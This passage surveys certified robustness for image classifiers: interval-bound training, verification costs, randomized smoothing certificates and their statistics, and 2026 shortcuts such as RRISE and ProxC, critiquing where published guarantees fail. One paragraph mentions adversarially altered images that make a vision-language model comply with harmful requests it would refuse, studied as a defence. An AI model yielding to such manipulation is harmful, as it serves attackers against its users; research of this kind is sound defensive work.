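At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, both accuracies have risen by about 11 points since 2018. The table leaves out the chained networks of Wong and colleagues because their figure isn't comparable. A slightly changed image can fail the first network's check even if the original passed, and the next network may then assign it a different class. One network's certificate therefore doesn't cover the whole chain.

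The gains from training on invalid bounds depend on the radius. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 64.54% certified accuracy, while the best method that trains on valid bounds, CROWN-IBP, reached 60.94% after Kaulen's group retuned the older methods. The gap was about twice as large before the retuning. At 8/255, and on MNIST at 0.3, the group got its best certified accuracy from plain interval training. Training on invalid bounds is therefore most useful when the radius is small and branch and bound can make up for the looser control during training.

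Progress at the larger radii has nearly stopped. In 2021, interval training reached 34.97% certified accuracy at 8/255, less than half a percentage point below the best figures in the table. A 2022 network called SortNet reached 40.39%, but it uses an architecture that limits how far the output can move under ℓ∞ changes, and it reached only 56.94% at 2/255. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao's group found 452 of the 10,000 test images on which none of six differently trained networks could be certified. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero, so some images seem to be hard for all these methods.

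Most of these figures are also somewhat inflated, because researchers in this field commonly tune training settings on the test images. Kaulen's group did the same to keep its results comparable. When the group tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Each certificate remains valid, but the published percentages overstate the share of new images that could be certified. Results also vary by up to half a percentage point between training runs, so the difference between 64.41% and 64.54% is not meaningful.

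Two methods from 2026 move further away from valid bounds. Both train a student network to imitate a teacher that was trained against attacks, while also lowering an interval loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) has the student match the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches only the teacher's output probabilities, and replaces the attack loss with a measure of how far the student's output on an attacked image is from the teacher's output on the clean one. That measure isn't even a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The paper nevertheless reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and up to 5.4 points more than feature matching in a direct comparison, so the best figures may now be higher than those in the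 table.

### Networks that are robust but too hard to verify

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is the share of images that remain undecided. For the interval-trained network on MNIST at 0.1, Mao's group report 98.26% and 98.27%, a difference of one image in 10,000. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the figures are 64.41% and 67.69%, which leaves 328 images that the verifier neither certified nor found a counterexample for. At 1,000 seconds each, they would take about 91 hours of computing without an answer.

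Comparing many networks multiplies the verification time. Kaulen's group used a data-centre graphics card and spent 1,585 hours verifying their selected SABR networks at 2/255 and 1,311 hours on the MTL-IBP ones. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds reduced these totals to 227 and 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest, so most of the extra time had added very little.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* now has a benchmark of six MTL-IBP networks, which includes images that a leading verifier couldn't settle. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. His group would rather have training methods aim for networks that are easy to verify than extend time limits. Making MTL-IBP networks easier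 to verify generally requires a larger α. De Palma's group found that less precise verifiers need larger values, and that ordinary accuracy falls steadily as α rises.

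## Randomized smoothing, with few noise samples in training and many in certification

Branch and bound has to analyse a network's internals, which limits it to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works on networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify a 50-layer classifier of ImageNet photographs when no other method could handle networks of that scale. The method adds random noise to images in both training and certification. Training needs one or a few noisy copies of each image per step, while certification typically uses 100,000.

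### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The smoothed classifier, as described earlier, returns the class that an existing network predicts most often when Gaussian noise corrupts the input x. Call that network the base classifier, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability of the winning class. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change to x whose ℓ2 length is below

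R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give a radius of 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B, where A is the predicted one. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The smoothed classifier still predicts A if the base classifier assigns more than half of the moved cloud to A. We know only that the base classifier assigns at most 1 − p of the original cloud to B, so the proof has to bound how much of the moved cloud it could assign to B.

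In the worst case, B occupies the points where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. This gives B the largest possible share of the moved cloud for its fixed share of the original. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.) For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. B's worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Because A holds a share p of the original cloud, this boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of length d, A's share is

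Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which is more than half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because the smoothed prediction changes just beyond R when the base classifier has this flat boundary. In the linear example with weights 3 and 4 and a margin of 2, the ℓ2 robust radius is 2/5 = 0.4. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy keeps its class with probability Φ(0.8) = 0.788, and the formula also gives 0.4. For other base classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, although the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

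The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the user must also make predictions by voting. Prediction takes far less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies, predicting the class of an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds, while certifying it took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker's change slightly shorter than R can't make the wrong class win, but it can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure usually abstains.

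### Training on one or a few noisy copies

The formula holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones. In high dimensions, almost every noisy copy lies far from the original and is unlike anything in the training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images, a method called Gaussian augmentation. Each training step draws fresh noise for each image and computes the usual loss on the noisy copy. The gradient from one draw varies a lot, but its expected value is exactly the gradient of the loss averaged over all noise. As with the random projections, the errors largely cancel over many steps.

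Later methods use training objectives closer to what the certifier measures. Salman and colleagues (2019) average the network's predicted probabilities over a few noisy copies of an image, attack that average, and train on the attacked image. MACER, by Zhai and colleagues (2020), estimates the certified radius from a few noisy copies and trains the network to increase it. Both methods apply a nonlinear function to an average over a few draws, so their gradients are biased as well as noisy. This could make training less effective, but it can't invalidate a later certificate.

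*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) trains a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level σ for each image. More noise allows larger radii but hides detail that the network needs, so the best σ differs between images. To label each training image, the method roughly estimates the radius at every candidate σ from only 100 noisy copies and records the σ with the largest result. A wrong label can lead to a poor choice of σ, but not to a false certificate.

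For certification, Sun and colleagues run the full procedure on both classifiers, each with half the failure probability, and report the smaller radius. Within that radius, neither the chosen σ nor the predicted class can change. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that used image-dependent noise. The second classifier increased the computation per image by about 60%.

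### From vote counts to a certificate

The certifier has to estimate p from votes, and the obvious estimate is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the top class. In the linear example, where p is 0.788, a typical result is 79 votes out of 100. Substituting 0.79 into the formula gives a radius of 0.403, but the true radius is 0.4, so the certificate is false. Using the raw share would cause this error in about half of all runs, much like using the uncorrected medians of the random projections.

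The CERTIFY procedure of Cohen and colleagues replaces the raw share with a lower limit that is rarely too high:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and select the class with the most votes.
2. Draw a large new set (100,000) and count the votes for the selected class only.
3. Compute a lower limit on that class's probability, which is too high with probability at most α, the failure probability.
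4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson limit. If the class received k of n votes, the limit is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability α. Any smaller p would make k or more votes less likely. The limit uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for every n.

With 79 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.642 and the certified radius is 0.18, less than half the true value. With 100,000 copies and a vote share equal to p, the limit is 0.784 and the radius is 0.39. More samples make the certificate less conservative but leave its failure probability unchanged.

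The small first sample may select the wrong class. That class has a true probability of at most one half, so its lower confidence limit exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains. Using the same sample for both steps would weaken the guarantee. Suppose two classes each have a probability of exactly one half, so that no positive radius is valid. With separate samples, only the class selected beforehand can produce a false certificate. With a shared sample, either class can produce one by getting an unusually high count, so the bound on the chance of error doubles to 2α.

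The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) also treats all other classes as a single opponent. If several classes share the remaining votes, the strongest of them has less than 1 − p, and the more general formula

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is the probability of the runner-up, gives a larger radius. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, divides the failure probability between a lower limit on p and an upper limit on q. On a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

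### When every vote agrees

The difference between the raw share and a valid limit is greatest when all n noisy copies get the same class. The raw share is then 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so the formula would certify the image against changes of any size. But a class with p = 0.95 wins all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time.

For a unanimous vote, the Clopper–Pearson limit has a simple form. The probability of n votes in a row is pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

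p = α^(1/n).

The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Radius from the raw share | Valid lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Infinite | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | Infinite | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | Infinite | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Increasing the sample a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the radius by only 55%. A radius of 2.0, which is four times σ, would require about 218,000 unanimous votes. For a given σ and n, the certified radius therefore has a fixed maximum, however robust the classifier is, which is why graphs of certified accuracy against radius drop abruptly to zero at their right-hand end.

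Cohen and colleagues' summary table attributes 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 on ImageNet to σ = 0.5. This is a mistake, because the ceiling at that noise level is 1.91 with 100,000 votes. Their detailed results list the 19% under σ = 1, as does the corrected table below.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
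| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues smoothed a network with the same architecture as the largest one that Wong's group had released. The smoothed network had higher certified accuracy than Wong's at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the weight penalty in Wong's training method, which smoothing avoids. The certificates for smoothing hold with high probability, whereas Wong's are described as deterministic, so the figures for smoothing need a small correction.

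### From one image to a test set

If the failure probability is at most 0.001 per image, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most 10. Only images that aren't robust at the stated radius can receive false certificates, so the expected number reaches 10 only if none of the images are robust and every run fails at the maximum rate. If about 43% of the images are robust, the limit is about 6.

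Cohen and colleagues therefore call their reported figure "approximate certified accuracy". It is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returned the correct class with a radius at least as large as the stated one. The true certified accuracy is the share for which the smoothed classifier really is correct and robust at that radius, and nobody can observe it directly. An appendix to their paper gives a lower limit on it. Let m be the number of test images, Y the number that CERTIFY counts as certified, and ρ the accepted chance that the lower limit is wrong. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the certifier's noise, the true certified accuracy is at least

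(1/(1 − α)) × [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)].

The first α inside the brackets subtracts the expected share of false certificates. The last two terms, which come from Bernstein's inequality, allow for more false certificates than expected. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and both α and ρ at 0.001, a reported 43% has a lower limit of 42.8%. The ImageNet experiments used only 500 images, so a reported 49% has a lower limit of 48.0%.

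The paper omits this correction from its main results on the grounds that it is negligible for small α. That is reasonable for 10,000 images. On ImageNet, even a correction of a full percentage point is small compared with the sampling error, since a share of 49% in a sample of 500 photographs has a standard error of 2.2 points. The correction doesn't cover sampling error because it concerns only the images tested.

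Someone who needs all the certificates to be valid at once can use the union bound. For 10,000 images and a total failure probability of 0.001, each image is allowed a failure probability of one ten-millionth. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, this reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.80.

### Fresh noise

As with the geometric-mean certificate, the guarantee holds only if the certifier draws the noise after the network and the image are final. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can search for an image on which those draws give the top class unusually many votes. Training on the draws used for certification carries the same risk as training with fixed projections. In either case, the vote share may be well above p, and the Clopper–Pearson limit no longer has a known chance of error.

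Reusing noise between certificates is sometimes valid. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) consider a network that is compressed after certification, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers. They run the compressed network on some of the original noise draws and count how often its prediction differs from the original network's stored prediction. From this count they compute an upper limit ζ on the probability that the two networks disagree. Subtracting ζ from the original network's lower limit p gives a lower limit for the compressed network.

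The same draws can support both limits because the union bound doesn't require independence. For 8-bit weights, ζ averaged 0.009 on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1. Subtracting that from a limit of 0.95 on p would lower the limit to 0.941 and the radius from 1.64 to 1.56. Ugare and colleagues report certification up to 4.1 times as fast as starting from scratch. The argument holds only if the compression method doesn't depend on the noise draws. Someone who tries many compressed copies and keeps the one with the best result on the stored noise has to divide the failure probability among the copies.

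### Stopping early without breaking the guarantee

Many images don't need 100,000 votes. If 10 votes are split evenly between two classes, a large radius is already very unlikely, and if the first 1,000 agree, a small radius is already safe. But recalculating the limit as votes arrive and stopping once it is high enough has the same flaw as rerunning a certifier until it passes. So does drawing more votes when 100,000 are too few, because, as Voráček points out, the certifier has already used up its allowed probability of failure.

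Without a correction, repeated checks can destroy the guarantee. Suppose p is exactly 0.5, so no positive radius is valid. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, as votes accumulate, the lead of one class over the other will eventually exceed any threshold based on a fixed confidence level. A certifier that checks after every vote and stops at the first success will therefore eventually certify a positive radius for this image.

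Voráček solves the problem with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and the probability that any of these intervals does not contain p is at most α. The certifier can therefore stop at any time, for any reason.

One construction uses the union bound and recalculates the interval only when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on. It gives the k-th recalculation a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α even if the sampling never ends. The certified radius is only slightly smaller than with a single test planned in advance. After 131,072 unanimous votes, the 17th recalculation has a failure probability of α/306 and, with σ = 0.5, certifies a radius of 1.86, compared with 1.94 for the single test.

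The other construction imagines a gambler who bets on the votes. The game for testing a candidate value of p multiplies a stake on the top class by 1/p if the next vote goes to that class, and a stake against it by 1/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the candidate is the true value, the game is fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000 units. (This is Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously.) If the gambler reaches 1,000 units, the certifier rules out that candidate with α = 0.001.

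The gambler divides the money according to a running estimate of p, (votes for the class + ½)/(votes so far + 1). Against the candidate 0.5, if every vote is for the class, successive votes multiply the money by 1, 1.5, 1.67, 1.75 and so on, and the money passes 1,000 at the 13th vote. A test planned in advance would need 10 votes to rule out 0.5, so being able to stop at any time requires three extra votes in this case.

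Voráček measured how many votes it takes on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image can be certified at a given ℓ2 radius, and compared this with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues. That method tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn and splits the failure probability evenly among them.

| Radius | Fixed stages (Horváth and colleagues) | Union-bound sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
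| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The savings depend on the network. After retraining, the betting sequence still needed fewer votes than the earlier method at all three radii, but at radius 2.0 the difference was only 17%. Images whose p is very close to the required value can take an enormous number of votes, so a practical certifier still needs a maximum number of votes, after which it abstains.

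### A less conservative interval

The Clopper–Pearson limit usually fails less often than α allows, because a count of votes can take only n + 1 values. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, for instance, the limit never exceeds 0.933, so it can't be wrong for any image whose p is above that. Voráček uses up the unused failure probability by adding one more random number, W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a unanimous vote, the limit changes from α^(1/n) to

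(α/W)^(1/n).

With W = 0.5, 100 votes and σ = 0.5, the radius rises from 0.75 to 0.78. The new interval fails to contain p with probability exactly α for every p, and Voráček proves that no valid interval is better at excluding values that are too low. The improvement is largest near the ceiling, where the ordinary limit is most conservative.

If W is below α, a unanimous vote gives a limit of 1 and an infinite certified radius. The guarantee allows for this because its probability is at most one in a thousand, but anyone who sees W can tell that the certificate is worthless. The guarantee also holds only if the user keeps the first value of W, because redrawing until the radius improves is another form of stopping when the result looks good.

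### Predicting the loss from fewer samples

A normal approximation is helpful for deciding how many samples to use. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, replace the Clopper–Pearson limit with

share of votes − z × √(share × (1 − share)/n),

where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. They assume that p is at least 0.7 for nearly all images and combine this limit with a simple approximation of Φ⁻¹. The average certified radius with n samples is then about

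1 − 1.64z/√n

times the radius with unlimited samples. This predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 samples, 83% with 1,000, 95% with 10,000 and 98% with 100,000. The linear example agrees well, since its certified radii of 0.18 and 0.39 are 45% and 98% of the true 0.4.

Seferis and colleagues tested the prediction on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Attackers can alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers kept the request fixed, added noise to the image, and had a second language model judge each answer harmful or harmless. Image changes smaller than the certified radius can't alter the majority verdict. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and half the radius with 10,000. The formula predicts 56% and 49%. On four data-centre graphics cards, 100 samples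 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, so a user might well accept the smaller radius.

The certificate holds for the judge's verdicts however often the judge is wrong. To extend it to whether the answers are actually harmful, the paper assumes that the judge mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones as often as the reverse, and proves that any error rate below one half is then acceptable. This result does not hold if the judge's errors are one-sided. For example, if 40% of the answers are harmless and the judge misses half of the harmful ones, it will call 70% harmless with an overall error rate of only 30%.

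The normal approximation can't replace the Clopper–Pearson limit in a certificate. After a unanimous vote, the square root is zero, the limit is 1 and the radius is again infinite. The approximation can also fail when the vote isn't unanimous. If p is 0.93 and n is 100, the normal limit exceeds p whenever the class gets 98 or more votes. This happens in 2.6% of runs, 26 times the allowed failure probability of 0.001. Seferis and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson for their certificates, but their printed procedure selects the class and bounds its probability on the same sample, which can double the failure probability.

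Predicting the certified radius without sampling saves even more computation, but the resulting guarantees hold only on average over inputs. All smoothing guarantees also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

### Two certified radii that an attack contradicted

Clopper–Pearson limits apply to vote counts, but a smoothed regression model returns an average of numerical predictions, so certifying it requires estimating other quantities. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, studied a network that predicts the angle of a rotated digit. They certified that no change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below a certain value can move the average prediction by more than 10 degrees. The certificate depends on the mean and variance of the predictions under noise, and on how steeply the mean changes with the input.

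In the simplest version, with variance C and gradient norm G, the average can move by at most

√(C − σ²G²) × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G

for a change of length R. The certifier finds the largest R that keeps this below the tolerance. The version used for digits also takes account of the mean and the limited range of angles. Zhang and Frank estimate C and G from 10,000 noise draws, with confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem. Such intervals reach their stated confidence only as the sample grows without limit, and the paper acknowledges that they have no strict guarantee for a finite sample.

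An attack on the smoothed model was then tried on 100 digits and found no violation within the certified radius for 98 of them. For the other two, it moved the prediction by more than 10 degrees at a distance inside that radius. The certified radius was 2.6 times that distance for one digit and 1.5 times for the other.

Zhang and Frank attribute both cases to finite-sample error and consider 2% consistent with the 5% that their confidence level allows. The comparison is weak support because an attack finds only some false certificates. Most certificates also had a lot of slack. The attack needed on average 3.4 times the certified distance where it succeeded within its search range. Many intervals could therefore miss the true values without causing a violation that an attack would find.

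The two discrepancies are also probably too large to be ordinary sampling error. When the researchers tested convergence on one digit, the radius from 10,000 draws was within 5% of its large-sample value. That digit may have been an easy case, but an error of 160% would require an extremely unusual sample or a network whose outputs are much harder to estimate on some digits. The calculation also uses the mean without a confidence interval, which is a further gap in the guarantee, though probably a small one with so many draws.

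A difference in how the certificate and the attack average angles could explain larger discrepancies. The certificate bounds the plain average, which treats angles as ordinary numbers, while the attack uses a circular average, which treats them as directions. Suppose the network predicts 100 degrees for 51% of the noisy copies of an image and −80 degrees, the opposite direction, for the other 49%. This could happen with a 0 or an 8, which looks much the same upside down. If a small change to the image reverses the two shares, the plain average moves from 11.8 to 8.2 degrees, well within the tolerance, but the circular average changes from 100 to −80 degrees. The attack would then report a violation even though the certificate was valid for the plain average.

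Sampling could also make the attack wrong. It estimates the smoothed prediction at every step from the same 2,000 noise draws, so it can find a change that works for those draws but not for the true average.

The paper reports no experiment that separates these explanations, so the cause of the two failures isn't established. Recomputing the affected digits' certificates with a much larger set of fresh noise samples would show whether sampling error had inflated the radii. Repeating the attack on the same digits against the plain average, and confirming any violation with new noise, would show whether the certificates were false for the quantity they describe.

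## Fast substitutes for certificates that are right on average

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of network evaluations per input. Three proposals from 2026 use a substitute that needs about one. RRISE and ProxC check their substitutes on a sample of inputs and limit how often they are wrong on average. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing has no such check, and its published results show how far wrong an unchecked substitute can be.

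### A radius from a linear approximation

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of noise instead of sampling it. Their program runs the network once on the clean input and computes how the output of the second-to-last layer responds to small input changes. It then treats the network as linear up to that layer, so Gaussian noise in the input becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores. The variance of the scores also includes a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and puts the Clopper–Pearson limit for this count into the smoothing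 formula.

This method cut the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on a data-centre graphics card, and from 691 seconds to 1.4 for a smaller network on a Raspberry Pi 4.

The radius that Lin and colleagues compute is an estimate of a bound, although they call the certification "statistically sound". The Clopper–Pearson limit controls only the error from drawing a finite number of lists. The count doesn't include the network's votes on noisy images, so the limit would be just as tight if the Dirichlet distribution were completely wrong. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one when the scores vary little, but the theorem contains an unspecified constant, doesn't cover the linear approximation, and isn't used to compute the radius.

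Suppose a network with one input has zero slope at the original input but predicts a different class everywhere more than 0.1 away. With σ = 0.5, the network assigns about 84% of noisy copies to the other class. In the linear approximation, however, the noise has no effect (ignoring the uncertainty about the weights). All 100,000 draws therefore give the original class, and the program certifies a radius of about 1.9 for a class that the smoothed classifier doesn't predict.

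The published comparison suggests that such errors are common. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 reached a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and 0.8% at radius 0.5, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reached 85.4% and 81.1%. On ImageNet at radius 0, ordinary smoothing reached 0.4% and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing 67.0%. Lin and colleagues present this as an improvement in robustness, but both methods are supposed to measure the same probability, which 100,000 real votes determine to within about half a percentage point. If the two methods used the same CIFAR-10 network, the new certificates are inconsistent with the votes for about three quarters of the test images. The certified radius isn't valid for the linear approximation either, because the smoothing theorem requires one fixed base classifier and the approximation is a different function at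 every input.

### What a held-out sample can guarantee

Comparing the substitute with real votes on a few hundred images would have exposed this problem. Conformal calibration turns such a comparison into a guarantee about future inputs.

In split conformal prediction, developers take a held-out set of inputs that they did not use for training and compute how much the substitute overstates the true value for each one. The method assumes the held-out inputs and the next input are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. With 99 held-out inputs, the next overstatement is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the 95th smallest held-out value at most 5% of the time. Subtracting that value from the substitute's future outputs therefore gives numbers that are too high at most 5% of the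 time. This guarantee holds for any network, but the 5% is an average over held-out sets and future inputs.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to a rule with an adjustable threshold. Suppose a program approves every input whose score exceeds the threshold, and the developers can tell which held-out approvals are wrong. Raising the threshold can only remove wrong approvals. The procedure picks the lowest threshold at which

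(wrong approvals + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of held-out inputs and α is the permitted error rate. With 500 inputs and α = 5%, it allows 24 wrong approvals.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next input as a wrong approval. If the developers knew that input's outcome, they could choose the threshold from all n + 1 inputs, and by exchangeability the average probability of wrongly approving the next one would be at most α. The actual threshold is at least as strict because it is calculated as if the next input were a wrong approval.

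### RRISE and its 25% failure level

In RRISE, Park and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the result of the vote. They start from the base classifier and retrain its last layer to output the class shares that 10,000 noisy copies of each training image produced. One pass on a new image, without noise, then gives an estimate q of the winning class's probability. The program subtracts an offset δ and computes the radius

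σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

For example, q = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.25 give a radius of 0.32.

The offset δ comes from conformal calibration. For each held-out image, the program draws noisy copies and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability of the surrogate's class. This limit is too high with probability at most β. The program subtracts the limit from the surrogate's estimate q to get the overstatement. It then ranks the overstatements and sets δ to the ranked value that a new image's overstatement exceeds with probability at most γ. By the union bound, q − δ is a valid lower limit for a new image with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

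In the main comparison, β is 0.001 and γ is 0.249, so the total failure level is 25%. With 1,000 held-out images, δ is the 752nd smallest overstatement, so it is too small for up to 248 of those images.

Park and colleagues also state that if the radius is positive, the surrogate's class matches the smoothed classifier's with the same probability, 1 − β − γ. Their proof shows only that at most 25% of all inputs have both a positive radius and an invalid limit. If only half of the inputs had a positive radius, up to half of their certificates could be false.

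The table compares certified accuracy at any positive radius with that of ordinary smoothing. The last column gives the number of images a user must certify before RRISE saves more computation than its preparation required.

| Data | 10,000 votes per image | RRISE | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,009 |
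| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,022 |

The largest gap is 0.84 percentage points. Preparing the surrogate takes 10,000 votes per training image, so the break-even point is close to the number of training images. Against methods that stop sampling early, Park and colleagues report a break-even point of 180,000 to 210,000 images on CIFAR-10, but their own formula and average vote counts give about 69,000 to 85,000, which is more favourable to RRISE.

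The sampling baseline also ran at a failure level of 25%, but the comparison is still uneven because sampling can reach a much lower level with only a slightly smaller radius. If the true probability is 0.8, going from 25% to 0.1% with 10,000 votes shortens the typical radius by about 4%. For RRISE, a lower level requires a larger offset, set by the surrogate's worst errors. At a total failure level of 1%, the offset δ is the 992nd smallest of 1,000 overstatements.

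In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeat the calibration at 10%, 5% and 1%. They note that the larger offset can shrink the radii and leave no images with a lower limit between 0.5 and 0.75, just above the certification threshold. The 0.84-point gap therefore applies only to the 25% level. Certified accuracy also counts false certificates as successes, so a close match with sampling doesn't show that the individual radii are valid.

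### An image that an attacker has already changed

An ordinary smoothing certificate is valid regardless of where the received image came from. If an attacker moved the image by less than the certified radius of the received image, the ball of that radius around the received image contains the original, so the smoothed classifier assigns both the same class.

The RRISE guarantee doesn't cover attacked images, because its offset is valid only for images drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The surrogate is also an ordinary network that sees the image without noise, so nothing in the method limits how much a small change can raise q. If an attacker finds a change that makes the surrogate assign probability 0.99 to the wrong class, then with an offset of 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the program certifies that class at a radius of 0.39.

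A valid certificate for the clean image doesn't help either. It means that the smoothed classifier gives one class throughout the ball, but a user of RRISE instead runs the surrogate, which may give a different class on the changed image. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, and suggest monitoring or recalibration when the inputs change. That could handle a new camera or a change of season, but an attacker can tailor each image to the current surrogate.

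### Tying the risk to the unseen clean image

Zargarbashi and colleagues designed ProxC so that its average guarantee still holds under perturbation. It replaces the certificate with what they call a proxy. The program gets a label from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image, as in ordinary smoothing. It then adds noise to the image once more and approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold.

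To set the threshold, the program runs the full smoothing certificate once on each of 200 to 500 clean held-out images, which need no labels. It counts an approval as potentially wrong if smoothing doesn't certify that image at the chosen radius r. The argument then has four steps:

1. If smoothing certifies the clean image, no change within r alters the label. A false approval is possible only for clean images that smoothing doesn't certify.
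2. Whether smoothing certifies the clean image depends on that image alone. The user may never see it, but the attacker can't alter its status.
3. The attacker can make approval of the noisy copy more likely, but only to a limited extent. By the smoothing theorem, a change of length r can raise a probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).
4. This function curves downwards, so the same limit applies to the average probability over all images. If the rate on clean images is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), the rate after any attack is at most α.

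With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit on clean images is 2.7%. Only the original clean image has to be exchangeable with the held-out ones.

The algorithm as printed doesn't quite match this argument. Step 3 requires the same approval test before and after the attack, but the program checks the score of whichever label won the vote on the received image. Suppose the classifier assigns 51% of an uncertified image's noisy copies to class A with a score of 0.6, and 49% to class B with a score of 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, calibration checks A's score and records no approval. If a tiny change to the image makes B the winner, the program checks B's score instead and approves about half the time.

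Comparing the threshold with the highest score of any class would fix this, and the paper mentions such a test as an example. Step 1 has a smaller gap, because a close vote over 50 copies can change the label by chance even when smoothing certifies the clean image.

### One approval in 25

The table gives the results for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, as percentages of all test images. The second-to-last column comes from the formula above, and the last column is the number of unsupported approvals divided by the number of all approvals.

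| Radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Approved but not certified | Limit on clean images | Unsupported share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79 | 72.88 | 4.17 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.11 | 2.29 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 46.29 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 29.01 | 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

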